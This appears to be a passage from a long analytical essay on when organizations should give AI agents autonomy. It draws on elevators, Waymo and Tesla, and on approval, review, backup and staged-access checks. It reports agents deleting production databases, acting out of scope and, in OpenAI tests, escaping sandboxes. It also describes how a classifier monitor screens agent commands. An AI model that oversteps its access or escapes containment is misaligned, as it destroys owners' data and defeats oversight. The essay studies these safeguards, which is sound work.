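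In January 2026, more than nine years after the video, Tesla began giving some passengers in Austin, Texas, rides with no employee in the car. The driving software it was then selling to car owners still required them to supervise.

### Why elevators kept their operators

Unlike Tesla, Elisha Otis showed his audience what happened when a part failed. At an exhibition in New York in 1854, he stood on a raised platform and had its rope cut. The rope's tension had kept a spring bent. Without that tension, the spring straightened and pushed catches into notched rails on either side, stopping the platform after a few inches.

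Otis demonstrated his elevator brake by breaking the rope in front of an audience, because people already knew that a hoist could go up and down but feared that the rope would break. The brake is also an early example of limiting damage, since it works whatever caused the rope to fail. The demonstration did not cover other ways an elevator can hurt people, such as a door that opens onto an empty shaft or a car that stops a foot below the floor.

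A New York store installed Otis's first passenger elevator in 1857, and as elevators spread, employees ran them. By the 1890s, Otis's company was selling elevators that passengers could run by pressing a button. These went mostly into houses and small apartment buildings. Operators were still common in office towers and department stores in the 1950s, about a century after the demonstration.

Part of the delay was technical. Early push-button elevators served one call at a time, which would have caused long waits in a busy office building. A good operator collected passengers from several floors, stopped level with each floor and watched the doors. Automatic leveling spread in the early twentieth century, but systems that could coordinate a bank of elevators through the morning rush arrived only around 1950.

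Passengers were also uneasy. The elevator historian Lee Gray told NPR in 2015 that people would walk into an elevator without an operator and walk straight out. Landlords liked to offer tenants a uniformed attendant, and operators' unions defended the jobs.

A strike did much to change building owners' minds about automatic elevators. In September 1945, about 15,000 elevator operators and other building workers in New York stopped work for several days, and many tenants of tall buildings could not get to their offices. Owners saw how much they depended on operators, whose wages were also rising. Meanwhile, manufacturers added emergency telephones, stop buttons and doors that reopened when they touched somebody, and advertised the elevators as safe and easy to use. Passengers got used to them within a few years.

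Of the five cases, this one best supports the view that autonomy often comes too late, though the support is only partial. Push-button elevators had worked reliably for half a century, which probably justified removing operators from small buildings sooner than many owners did. In towers, the technology was not good enough until about 1950. A tower owner who dismissed the operators in 1920 because of a demonstration in a four-story house would have had long lines in the lobby.

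### Waymo's expansion by area

In October 2015, Steve Mahan, who is blind, rode alone through Austin in a small car with no steering wheel or pedals. The car belonged to Google's self-driving project, which became the company Waymo the following year. The car did drive itself on public roads, but this was one trip in conditions the company had chosen.

Waymo used staged access rather than treating the ride as proof of reliability, and made each new area or type of road a separate step. It started testing cars with nobody at the wheel near Phoenix, Arizona, in 2017, and opened a driverless service to the public there only in October 2020, five years after Mahan's ride. San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta followed. Ordinary passengers could not take freeway trips until November 2025.

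By going slowly, Waymo built a safety record in the places where its cars drive. It reported that its cars had traveled 127 million miles without a human driver through September 2025, with about 90% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities.

Critics object that Waymo's own researchers produced the main comparisons and that the result depends on which human drivers they chose as the benchmark. An average may include drivers who are tired or drunk, or in old cars with poor brakes. Waymo does release its crash data so outsiders can repeat the calculation.

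A reduction in deaths is harder to demonstrate because deaths are so rare. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organization RAND calculated in 2016 that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its death rate was below that of American drivers. That figure comes from applying the 3/n rule to a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. At that rate, drivers no safer than average would have a 25% chance of covering 127 million miles without a death. Waymo's record is therefore only weak evidence of fewer deaths, although it is strong evidence of fewer serious injuries.

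An overall crash rate can also hide a specific fault. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because cars had illegally driven past school buses that had stopped for children. People noticed the violations because the buses had cameras. The Austin school district had counted about 20, some after Waymo had changed the software to prevent them. None caused an injury, so they did not affect the injury figures.

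In California, Waymo needed permits from two state agencies, which sometimes refused. San Francisco officials complained in 2023 that driverless cars were getting in the way of fire crews, but the state allowed Waymo and its rival Cruise to expand that August. In October, a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, and the state suspended Cruise's permits. Cruise's owner, General Motors, gave up on the robotaxi business the next year.

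Cruise had also expanded in stages, under the same regulators. This did not prevent the accident, but it meant Cruise had hundreds of cars on the road at the time rather than hundreds of thousands. Arizona, by contrast, required little permission, so Waymo's caution around Phoenix was largely its own decision.

### What differed between the cases

The quality of the demonstration does not predict the outcome very well, and the circumstances of use seem to explain more. Watson's demonstration was among the most honest of the five, but the hospital project that followed was a costly failure. Tesla and Waymo each showed a car driving itself, a year apart, but then handed over control in very different ways.

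| Case | Could people undo a mistake? | Who bore most of the loss? | Did anyone measure results in use? | Who could refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation program | Yes, by correcting the text | Government agencies | Yes, years later | The agencies |
| Watson at MD Anderson | Yes, as doctors would have made the decisions | Donors and the hospital | Only in an internal pilot | The hospital and the university |
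| Tesla's Autopilot | Not after a crash | Drivers and bystanders | Yes, but without a fair comparison | Regulators, mostly after the sale |
| Elevators | Not after a fall | Passengers | Yes, through decades of daily service | Owners and passengers |
| Waymo | Not after a crash | Passengers and other road users, with Waymo liable | Yes, with published data | State agencies in California |

Mistakes that people could correct mostly wasted money. Editors reviewed bad translations, and an oncologist would have reviewed a bad treatment recommendation. Sponsors could therefore tolerate poor results for a long time, and the government kept funding translation research for a decade before ALPAC added up the cost. But no later check can reverse a crash. Most of the retailer's layout repairs can be corrected, as translations can, but deleting the order database without a backup is closer to a crash.

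Measurements helped only when they matched the decision being made. The figure of nearly 90% from MD Anderson's own pilot measured agreement with doctors on data from a records system that the center later replaced. Tesla published crash rates for Autopilot, but it compared mostly highway miles with all kinds of driving, which has more crashes per mile. Waymo's comparison is more useful because it uses human crashes from the same cities, but it did not reveal the problem with school buses.

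Automation sometimes put people at risk who could not refuse it. An office worker in 1950 who was nervous about an automatic elevator could walk out of it. Naibel Benavides Leon had not bought a Tesla or agreed to share the road with one on Autopilot, and the regulator who might have objected for her could act only after the cars were on sale. California's agencies could refuse on behalf of pedestrians, but they refused Cruise only after somebody had been hurt. The customers whose orders are in the retailer's database are in much the same position as the pedestrians, since nobody asked them about the agent's credentials.

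These five cases are too few to give a useful failure rate. If Watson and Tesla are counted as failures, two out of five would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 85%, even in a random sample. These cases are not a random sample, because people remember them for being spectacular. Thousands of other products had a good demonstration and then worked or disappeared without leaving an audit or a court case behind. The count also depends on which cases are chosen, and including Cruise instead of Waymo would have raised it from two to three. Testing whether adoption after a demonstration predicts failure would require larger samples that include the forgotten cases.

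We also can't tell from these cases what caused the differences. Waymo owns its cars, pays when they crash, equips them with more sensors than Tesla uses and decides where they may drive. Tesla sold its cars to people who took them wherever they liked. Any of these differences could explain much of the gap between the two records, and Waymo might have expanded just as slowly if it had never put Steve Mahan in a car.

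## Which organizational checks slow the handover and which ones work

An online retailer needs no permit to let an agent change its order database, so it imposes most of the checks on that decision itself. Each check takes time, either once before the agent gets autonomy or every day afterward. A check is worth having if it prevents enough damage to justify that time, and some of the most familiar checks seem to prevent very little.

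### Approving each action

On rung 3, the agent shows a person each command before running it and waits for an answer. This delays every action until the person responds, so an agent that finds a fault at 2 a.m. may wait until the office opens. The main weakness is approval fatigue, in which people who have seen many harmless requests start approving new ones without reading them.

Anthropic ran an experiment to see how much protection approval gives. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study. They knew that somebody was evaluating them but not what for. Partway through each session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The share was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. (People who click quickly also reach their fiftieth request sooner,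 so some of this decline may reflect who got that far.)

An automated check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers blocked only six that it had allowed. Requiring both would have blocked 943, barely more than the automated check alone.

The check is a separate language model that compares what the agent is about to do with what the user asked for. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the model does not receive the agent's explanations, so a plausible but mistaken one can't influence it. Low-risk actions such as reading a file skip the check. When the check blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue, and after repeated blocks it goes back to asking the user.

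The testers worked in an artificial setting, not on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful than a developer at the retailer would have. They also knew somebody was evaluating them, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic sells the agent and earns more when it runs longer, so it has an interest in showing that approvals are unnecessary.

The automated check did worse in Anthropic's own earlier test. The company collected 52 real cases in which its agent had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and the check missed 17% of them, or about nine. In most of the misses, it recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. It also blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, though the agent usually only had to try again. Anthropic writes that someone who carefully reads every request may be worse off with the check.

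Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users had chosen their own settings, and a language model graded the harm, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

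Anthropic made auto mode, which relies on this check, the default in August 2026, but at first left it optional for Enterprise customers so that their administrators could review the change. Somebody who used to approve everything by reflex is probably safer as a result, but somebody who read every request may not be. People who had already chosen another default, including those who had chosen to bypass all checks, kept it unless they accepted an offer to switch.

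Even a weak check can be worth its cost if it prevents a large enough loss. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one request in 10,000 is dangerous and that a developer who earns $75 an hour spends ten seconds reviewing each request. Reviewing 10,000 requests takes about 28 hours and costs about $2,100. At a catch rate of 13.6%, the retailer would pay about $15,000 in developers' time for each dangerous command it stops. That is worth paying to save a $5 million database, but not to prevent a misplaced button. An automated check that catches more and uses a few tokens is better value in both cases.

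People may also review an agent's work better when they make fewer, larger decisions. Claude Code's users reject 39% of its plans but only 3% of its requests to take a single action, though they may reject a plan only because they disagree with its design. The retailer could have a developer approve one plan for the night's repairs and let the agent carry it out, as long as something other than the developer's attention keeps the agent to the plan.

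### Asking a second person

Many companies require someone other than the author to approve a change before it goes live. The reviewer may see what the author missed, but the change has to wait until the reviewer is free, and the review takes time from their own work.

Amazon may have extended this requirement after four severe incidents hit its shopping site in one week in March 2026. One of them locked customers out of checkout and their accounts for about six hours, according to Roytburg (2026), in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop*. A briefing note listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the characteristics of a "trend of incidents", according to *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026), a Financial Times story carried by Ars Technica. Somebody deleted the reference to AI before the company met to discuss the outages. The Decoder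 reports that junior and mid-level engineers now needed a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change.

Amazon denies this. It says it introduced no new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools, that only one of the incidents involved such a tool, and that none involved code written by AI. In that one case, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki.

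The two accounts may be partly compatible. The Safety Mag's *Amazon imposes 90 day 'code safety reset' after outages* describes reports that engineers on the affected systems temporarily needed extra approvals, had to document their changes and had to follow automated reliability checks. If those rules covered everyone working on the systems, Amazon could truthfully deny that they were aimed at AI users. Dave Treadwell, the executive responsible for the shopping site's infrastructure, had told staff to expect "controlled friction" in changes to the site's most critical parts, according to Roytburg.

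Neither account shows whether extra approvals reduced outages. A senior engineer might have recognized that the advice was outdated, or might have relied on the same wiki. Amazon also wrote that the mistake had a broader impact than its systems should have allowed. A limit on how much of the site one change can affect would have reduced the damage even if the reviewer had missed the mistake.

The best-known research on approvals comes from DORA, a program now owned by Google that has studied software teams since 2015. It distinguishes review by a colleague during development from external approval by a senior manager, for example, or a change advisory board (a committee that decides which changes may go live). In 2019, DORA found that external approval slowed delivery, and found no evidence that it was associated with fewer failed changes. In *Accelerate* (2018), Nicole Forsgren, Jez Humble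 and Gene Kim had already reported that external approval was associated with slower delivery and slower recovery, but not with a lower failure rate. They call it "worse than having no change approval process at all" in a passage quoted in Team Topologies' *When DORA metrics meet governance in banking*.

DORA gives two reasons. Board members are often too far from the work to understand what a change will do, and slow approval leads teams to save up their changes and release them in large batches, which are riskier and harder to repair. Companies that respond to an outage by adding approvals may therefore make another outage more likely.

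Boards may still be useful despite these findings. A company may create a board because its systems keep failing, so a failure rate equal to that of companies without boards could mean that the board helped. The failure rate also counts a misplaced button and a lost database as one failed change each, so it would hardly change if a board prevented one disaster in ten years. The studies predate today's agents, too. Still, anyone who proposes a board as a safeguard should have better evidence than a feeling of safety.

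DORA recommends review by colleagues, backed by automated tests, with more scrutiny for high-risk changes. The rule reported at Amazon would resemble this if its senior engineers worked on the same code as the people who wrote the changes, but would be closer to approval by a board if they came from elsewhere.

Agents make human review harder to sustain because they produce more to review. Baolin and Harvey, in *Balancing AI tensions*, describe 1,110 comments that Google engineers wrote in 2025 about working with AI. Engineers often spent the time they saved writing code on checking it, and much of the burden moved from authors to reviewers. Baolin and Harvey also cite DORA's 2025 finding that greater use of AI goes with more software delivered but less stable delivery. Google Cloud (2025) attributes the instability to companies that make more changes without strong automated tests and quick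 feedback. These are again associations, but the explanation is plausible.

Suppose a senior developer at the retailer can review 12 changes a day, and agents raise the number submitted for review from 8 a day to 16. The backlog grows by four a day. After 20 working days, 80 changes are waiting, and a new one waits almost seven working days for review. The developer can clear the backlog only by reading less carefully, which brings back the problem with approving each action.

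Companies seem to be responding mostly with automation. InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026) reports that Spotify changed its testing, its monitoring and its ability to roll back code. Google's *The ROI of AI-assisted Software Development* (2026) advises companies to expect an unstable period after they adopt AI, and to expand testing and change approval as the volume of code grows.

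The instability may already be fading. *Your AI software factory has an inventory problem* (Confident Commit newsletter, 2026) presents data from more than 22 million automated build-and-test runs in August 2026, collected by CircleCI, which sells automated testing. The share of successful runs on the main version of the code had recovered from a five-year low, but most teams were not delivering faster because reviewing and combining changes still took too long. If the data are representative, testing has kept up with agents better than review has.

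In *Agentic Code Review*, the engineer Addy Osmani argues that the review a change needs depends almost entirely on how much damage it could do. Osmani also cites GitHub's figure that an agent takes part in more than one in five reviews on its platform. A reviewing agent can clear the backlog, but it may share the blind spots of the agent that wrote the code if both run on the same model. The retailer could let automated tests check page layouts and have its senior developer review the few changes each week that touch payments or the order database.

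### Limiting what a mistake can do

Approvals and reviews depend on somebody noticing a mistake in time, whereas limits on the agent's access work even if nobody does. These limits take time to set up, but they don't delay the actions the agent is allowed to take.

Pan and colleagues found other limits besides read-only access in the deployed agents they studied. A few teams let an agent write only inside a sandbox, where automatic rules checked the result before it reached the live system. Some agents worked through a wrapper, an intermediate program that allowed only a few operations. Many teams also gave an agent to their own employees first, because employees could spot its errors and those errors had smaller consequences.

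One team gave its agent the same permissions as the person using it. This stops a junior employee from seeing confidential files through the agent, but an agent run by a senior developer may still have far more access than its task requires.

Pan and colleagues studied agents that had reached users, so their interviews cannot show that the limits caused the success. Stronger evidence comes from the rebuilt incidents, where nearly all the harm disappeared when Wang and colleagues removed the hazard. The main drawback is maintenance. Anthropic notes that somebody has to configure a sandbox for each new capability, and that tasks that need network access break the isolation.

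Backups limit the loss when the agent has dangerous access. They need to be stored where the agent's credentials don't work, unlike those at PocketOS, which were in the same volume as the live database. Suppose the retailer takes 60 orders an hour, worth $80 each, and copies the database every hour to an account that the agent can't use. In a deletion, it would lose at most about $4,800 in orders, plus the time to restore the copy, instead of $5 million. Under the decision rule, the amount of evidence the retailer needs before granting autonomy falls by almost the same proportion. But somebody has to practice restoring the copies, because an untested backup may be incomplete.

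Delayed deletion, like Railway's 48-hour delay, requires two extra days of storage and holds up only the deletion. It does not help if the agent overwrites every customer's address with the same wrong one, because nothing was deleted. The retailer would need an older copy. Neither backups nor delayed deletion can undo a sent email or a leaked customer list, so actions that could cause these need narrower permissions or a person's approval.

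### A refund agent in three steps

Staged access combines these limits with evidence from use. Suppose the retailer wants an agent to handle refunds. The retailer receives 200 valid requests a day, 180 for up to $50 and 20 for larger amounts up to $500. Each request costs $3 in staff time to handle. The agent can recommend or pay refunds but can't refuse them, so doubtful requests go to an employee.

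| Step | What the agent may do | Test | Threshold for the next step | Trigger for withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafting | Recommend a refund, which an employee pays | An employee decides five small requests a day before seeing the draft | 50 correct drafts in a row | A draft that uses another customer's data |
| Capped refunds | Pay up to $50 each and $5,000 a day | Employees check 20 payments a day, and decide all larger requests before seeing the draft | 500 correct drafts in a row for larger refunds | Two mistakes in the last 50 checks, or reaching the daily limit |
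| Wider authority | Pay up to $500 each and $10,000 a day | Employees check 20 small and five larger payments a day | None | One mistaken larger refund |

The thresholds come from the decision rule, which requires 3L/B successes in a row. Here B is $3 and L is at most the cap on a single refund, so the required number of successes equals the cap in dollars. Reaching the first threshold takes ten working days, and reaching the second takes another 25.

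The employee decides before seeing the draft because a careless approval would otherwise look like a success. Suppose the agent gets 20% of its drafts wrong. If employees notice every error, the chance that 50 drafts in a row appear correct is about 1 in 70,000. If they notice only 13.6% of errors, as Anthropic's testers did, the chance is about 25%. The retailer could also plant a few wrong drafts, as Anthropic planted commands, to see how many its employees catch.

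Success with small refunds cannot justify letting the agent decide larger ones. Most small requests concern clothes that don't fit, while a $400 request may concern a broken appliance and involve a warranty. So the retailer counts as evidence only the agent's drafts for larger refunds, which employees would have to decide anyway.

For small refunds, the agent breaks even at an error rate of 6%, since $3 is 6% of $50. At that rate, a batch of 50 checks would contain at least two mistakes about 81% of the time. An agent with a 1% error rate would trigger a withdrawal in about 9% of batches, which is inconvenient but costs little. For larger refunds, the break-even rate is 0.6%. At that rate, five checks a day would take about 33 working days to find a mistake. By then the agent would have made about four mistakes, costing at most $2,000 in total.

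The daily limit protects against failures that are not independent, such as repeated refunds to a fraudster who discovers a wording that always works. The payment system has to enforce it, because an agent might lose track of a limit that exists only in its instructions. Whenever the retailer changes the model, it should also return the agent to drafting, since the old results may no longer apply. The agent would need only two weeks to earn back the first step.

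This caution costs little. With capped refunds, the agent saves $540 a day and the checks cost $60. Waiting 25 more days to widen the agent's authority forgoes at most another $60 a day, or $1,500 in total. All these numbers are invented. A retailer with ten refunds a day would wait much longer for the same evidence, and might reasonably decide never to go beyond the $50 cap.

### Trying the agent on the buyer's own tasks

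Before any of these steps, the retailer could test the agent on past tasks. It could draw 100 repaired faults at random from its records, restore a copy of the shop as it was before each repair, and count how many the agent fixes. The retailer must hide the original repairs, or the agent may find and copy them.

Most of the trial's cost comes from preparing it. If each fault takes an hour to set up, 100 faults cost $7,500 in developers' time and delay the handover by a few weeks. But the retailer can reuse the faults to test the next model for little more than the cost of running that model. Retesting matters because new models sometimes break agents built around old ones, as Pan and colleagues found. Some teams kept running the old models alongside the new ones for this reason.

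Most of the teams interviewed had no such set of tasks. Fifteen of the 20 relied on user feedback, monitoring and comparisons between versions in use. The other five had built their own tests, one from scratch and four from existing material such as support tickets and logs. In regulated fields, collecting and labeling suitable data took months. Some tasks also can't be checked quickly. When an agent prepares an insurance claim, for instance, the team may not learn the result until the insurer pays or refuses. Code is easier to check because a developer can run it.

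A trial also shows how much work a prototype needs before it is usable. Baolin and Harvey note that AI can produce a prototype almost instantly, but handling unusual cases and connecting it to a company's systems can take longer than building it by hand would have. The retailer's managers saw none of this work in the four-minute demonstration. However, a trial of 100 tasks will almost certainly miss an error that occurs once in 5,000, so it can't replace limits on what the agent may delete.

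### Certificates, insurers and auditors

A buyer can also ask outsiders to vouch for an agent or its maker. Under the international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, a company can be certified as having a proper system for managing AI. The certificate covers the company's procedures rather than a particular agent's success rate, so an agent from a certified seller can still fail in the retailer's shop. Certifying the agent itself would be more informative, but unlike Otis's elevator brake, which stayed the same after it was tested, the agent would change with each new model and its certificate would lose value.

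Insurance could influence the handover more directly by putting a price on the risk beforehand. Suppose an insurer thinks the retailer has a 2% chance each year of losing its $5 million database. It would have to charge at least $100,000 a year, as much as the agent costs. If separate backups cut the loss to $50,000, the minimum premium would fall to $1,000. A head of engineering who had to budget for the higher premium would have a reason to set up backups before giving the agent its credentials. Full cover could have the opposite effect, since a retailer that expects the insurer to pay has less reason to be careful. Insurers therefore often require precautions and leave part of the loss with the customer.

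It is unclear how well insurance works as a check on agents. Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add standard clauses to general liability policies that exclude harm from generative AI, so some companies may have less cover than they assume. Nobody seems to have published enough claims data to show whether insured companies have fewer agent failures.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and set dates in January for standards on internal controls and for board reviews, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. These steps follow an accord that the companies signed with President Trump in September. The accord is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

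The audits might catch problems like those at OpenAI, whose agents escaped their sandboxes during tests. They could also give buyers better information about the models behind their agents, if the companies publish the results. But an auditor at Anthropic or OpenAI will not look at the retailer's credentials or ask where it keeps its backups. The audits may delay a model's release without affecting how quickly a customer gives it autonomy.

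### Which delays are worth having

Change boards are the hardest check to justify. They reliably slow delivery, and DORA found no sign that they reduce failures. Having a person approve every action is nearly as bad when requests arrive by the dozen, because it takes up people's time and teaches them to approve without reading. Approval makes more sense for rare actions that nobody can undo, such as emailing every customer, because a person who gets one request a week will probably read it.

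Separate backups, delayed deletion and spending limits give much more protection for the time they take, though the evidence comes mostly from reconstructed incidents and individual cases rather than comparisons between companies. Trials and staged access delay the handover, but they give the retailer useful evidence, and the delay can be short where mistakes do little damage. With a $50 cap, the agent could be paying refunds ten working days after an impressive demonstration, even if the managers had badly overestimated it.

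## Whether demonstration-led adoption predicts later failure

A trial on the retailer's own past faults would cost several thousand dollars and take a few weeks. The trial is easier to justify if companies that skip such trials have more trouble later. An adoption is demonstration-led if the company based its decision mainly on a demonstration by the seller or an internal enthusiast, and trial-led if it relied mainly on measured results from its own tasks. The claim is that, among comparable companies, demonstration-led adoptions fail more often than trial-led ones.

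The claim that demonstration-led adoption predicts later failure would be false if trial-led adopters failed just as often or more often. They could fail more often because a company whose agent has just passed 100 test tasks may trust it with a bigger job than it otherwise would. Most trial-led adopters will have watched a demonstration too, so the groups differ in what they had measured before deciding.

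### Why a list of failures cannot settle it

Suppose 1,000 companies adopt an agent, 800 after a demonstration and 200 without one, and 5% of each group has a serious failure within a year.

| Basis of the decision | Serious failure | No serious failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Own trial | 10 | 190 | 200 |

In this example, the basis of the decision has no effect on the failure rate. Demonstrations preceded 80% of all adoptions and 80% of the 50 failures. An investigator who examined only the failures could mistakenly blame the demonstrations.

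If s is the demonstration-led share of all adoptions, and those adoptions are r times as likely to fail as trial-led ones, then they account for rs/(rs + 1 − s) of the failures. When s is 80%, demonstration-led adoptions account for 89% of failures if they are twice as likely to fail as trial-led ones, 80% if they are equally likely, and 67% if they are half as likely. They would therefore make up most failures even if they were much safer than trial-led adoptions.

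To tell from a list of failures whether demonstration-led adoptions fail more often than others, an investigator has to know what share of all adoptions were demonstration-led. Demonstration-led adoptions that accounted for 80% of failures would be four times as likely to fail as other adoptions if they made up half of all adoptions, but less than half as likely if they made up 90%. Nobody seems to have published an estimate of that share for software agents, so the incident collections could not show whether demonstration-led adoptions fail more often, even if they recorded why each company adopted its agent.

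A list also contains only failures that somebody noticed and reported. Companies that test agents before adopting them probably also watch them more closely afterward. If trial-led adopters in the example notice 80% of their failures and demonstration-led adopters notice 40%, a survey would show failure rates of 4% and 2%. Demonstration-led adoption would look twice as safe because those companies watched their agents less closely.

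The groups may also differ in other ways that affect failure. Suppose that 10% of companies with weak controls, such as no separate backups, have a serious failure, compared with 2% of companies with strong controls, regardless of how they chose their agents. If three-quarters of demonstration-led adopters have weak controls and only a quarter of trial-led ones do, their failure rates will be 8% and 4%. An insurer could reasonably charge the demonstration-led group more, because how a company chose its agents predicts failure in this example. But forcing those companies to run trials would not reduce their failures unless it also led them to improve their controls.

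Early adoption causes a similar problem. A company that adopted an agent in early 2025 had a much weaker model, few other companies to learn from and more time for something to go wrong. If early adopters also relied more on demonstrations, failures due to these other causes would appear to result from that reliance.

Comparing only companies with equally strong controls might hide a real effect of demonstrations. If an impressive demonstration persuades managers to skip backups or grant wider access, the resulting weak controls are part of the harm it does. A fair comparison therefore needs a record of each company's controls from before anyone there saw the demonstration.

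### Abandoned projects and harmful agents

People use "failure" to mean either that a company abandoned a project before the agent reached live systems, or that the agent got access and then did harm. Suppose that of 100 projects that begin with a demonstration, eight give an agent production access, and one of those eight agents deletes customer records. A consultant could truthfully report that 92% of the projects failed, while a security company could truthfully report that one in eight agents caused serious harm.

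The 92 abandoned projects are evidence against the idea that demonstrations usually lead to early autonomy, because nearly all of these companies stopped before granting any. The projects may still have wasted a lot of money, and the eight grants of autonomy could have been premature. The boundary between a demonstration and real use is also not always clear. Lemkin described the app that lost its records at Replit as a demo, although it contained real data.

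The best-known figure for abandoned projects is 95%, which Challapally, Pease and colleagues (2025) reported in *The GenAI Divide*, a study from MIT's Project NANDA. Between January and June 2025, they interviewed representatives of 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at four industry conferences and reviewed more than 300 publicly disclosed AI projects. They studied generative AI in general rather than agents specifically.

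*The GenAI Divide* reported that 60% of organizations had investigated an AI tool built for a specific task, 20% had piloted one, and 5% had implemented one successfully. The 95% without a success included 40% that had never investigated such a tool and another 40% that had investigated one but not piloted it. A quarter of the organizations that ran a pilot succeeded. General-purpose chatbots did far better, with 50% of organizations piloting them and 40% implementing them.

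The researchers also define success in different ways. Alongside these figures, they define a successful tool as one that users or executives credited with a marked and lasting effect on productivity or profit. In the methods section, success means deployment beyond the pilot with measurable targets, which a modestly useful tool could also achieve. Elsewhere, they write that only 5% of pilots are "extracting millions in value", a much higher standard than either. They warn that the figures rest on interviews rather than company records. They also had an interest in the conclusion, because they recommend agents that remember and learn, and Project NANDA develops infrastructure for agents.

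People tend to drop the qualifications when they repeat such numbers. *Why AI Agents Fail in Production and How to Build Reliable Ones* (Chaney, 2026) states that nearly 95% of AI pilots never reach production, but names no source. The number may come from Challapally and colleagues, but in their data 75% of pilots did not reach production.

Their interviewees' comments about demonstrations are more useful here. One chief information officer (CIO) had seen "dozens of demos" that year and thought one or two of the products were useful. A head of procurement found some demonstrations impressive but relied on recommendations from peers. Conference demonstrations and panels accounted for only 9% of the ways leaders discovered AI products. These buyers do not sound easily swayed, though people seldom tell an interviewer that an impressive demonstration fooled them.

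The other popular figure comes from the advisory firm Gartner (2025), which predicted in June 2025 that companies would cancel over 40% of agentic AI projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear business value or inadequate risk controls. Gartner did not explain in its announcement how it arrived at 40%. It cited only one survey, in which 3,412 webinar attendees reported how much their organizations were investing in agents, which has little to do with cancellations. Gartner sells advice on such projects and used the announcement to promote a report on how to avoid failure.

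Gartner analyst Anushree Verma attributes most current projects to hype, much as the demonstration view would. But Verma says hype keeps companies from seeing what agents really cost and so stalls projects before production, which is nearly the opposite of giving agents control too early. Disappointment with sellers seems common. In an October survey by Gartner (2025), 45% of marketing technology leaders who were piloting or using agents said sellers' agents fell short of the promised business performance.

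Newer surveys also find many stalled projects, though they usually count companies rather than projects. Hale (2026), in *Enterprises need to connect AI to the right data*, reports that over half of firms have abandoned AI projects over unclear goals. In that figure, a firm that dropped one of forty projects counts the same as one that dropped all forty. In Dataiku's *Survey Highlights*, 52% of more than 800 senior data executives had delayed or blocked agents because they could not adequately explain what the agents did. Some companies may stop too few projects. Gross (2026), in *Fewer than 25% of enterprises have scaled AI successfully*, cites Gartner data suggesting that companies struggle partly because they don't know when to shut a project down.

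These figures, together with the tight limits that Pan and colleagues found on agents in live use, suggest that organizations often do not give agents broad access, even after an impressive demonstration. None of the figures supports a precise abandonment rate.

### Surveys of rogue agents

Most figures on the harm agents cause after they are given access come from companies that sell protection against it. The News International's *Over half of UK firms say an AI agent went rogue* (2026) covers a Harris Poll survey of 685 CIOs in eight countries. Dataiku, which sells software for building and managing AI, paid for the survey. Of the British CIOs, 53% had seen an agent break company policy in ways that affected the business or its customers, compared with 31% across all eight countries.

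The British group was probably small. An earlier poll in the same series included only 75 British CIOs out of 600, all from organizations with annual revenues above $500 million, according to IT Brief New Zealand. With 75 respondents, the 53% could be off by about 11 percentage points in either direction. Even the low end would be well above 31%, so the gap is probably real, but it applies to large companies rather than "UK firms" in general.

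Other surveys produced quite different figures because their questions differed. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports on a survey by the research firm EMA. The survey covered 202 technology and security leaders, far fewer of whom reported measurable consequences than out-of-scope behavior, according to DSG's *two thirds of enterprises have seen ai agents act out of scope*. *88% of UK firms have had an “agentic security incident”* (Kelly, 2026) reports the highest figure, which comes from the software company ServiceNow.

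| Survey | What respondents reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ServiceNow, UK | An "agentic security incident" in the past year | 88% |
| EMA | An agent acted outside its intended scope | 65% |
| EMA | This had a measurable impact on the organization | 29% |
| Dataiku, UK | An agent broke policy and affected the business or customers | 53% |
| Dataiku, eight countries | The same | 31% |

The two broad surveys that counted only incidents affecting the organization or its customers, EMA's and Dataiku's, both found that around 30% of companies had had one. That share depends heavily on how many agents each company runs. If every agent had a 1% chance of causing such an incident in a year, a company with 37 agents would have a 31% chance of seeing at least one, and a company with 75 agents would have a 53% chance. British companies could therefore have the higher figure simply because they run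 twice as many agents. In the same poll, 87% of British CIOs called the rapid spread of agents in their companies a challenge. Only 49% could provide an audit trail of what an agent had done, so they probably missed some incidents.

A lack of caution might explain the British figure, but the evidence for it is mixed. Decision Marketing's *UK data chiefs ‘most trusting and least cautious’ over AI* reports another Harris Poll for Dataiku, in which 43% of British data leaders had delayed or blocked an agent in the past year, the lowest share of any country and well below the American 58%. But Jitterbit, which sells automation software, describes British firms in *Running Fast to Get to the Middle* as conservative and methodical, with almost no project risk. Even if British firms are less cautious, a difference between countries cannot show that the less cautious companies within them had the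 incidents.

The larger problem is that none of these figures separates companies that relied on a demonstration from companies that ran a trial. Nor does a poll of 600 CIOs conducted for Dataiku, in which 74% regretted at least one major choice of AI vendor or platform in the previous 18 months. It would be useful to know what the other 26% did differently.

### The Epic sepsis model

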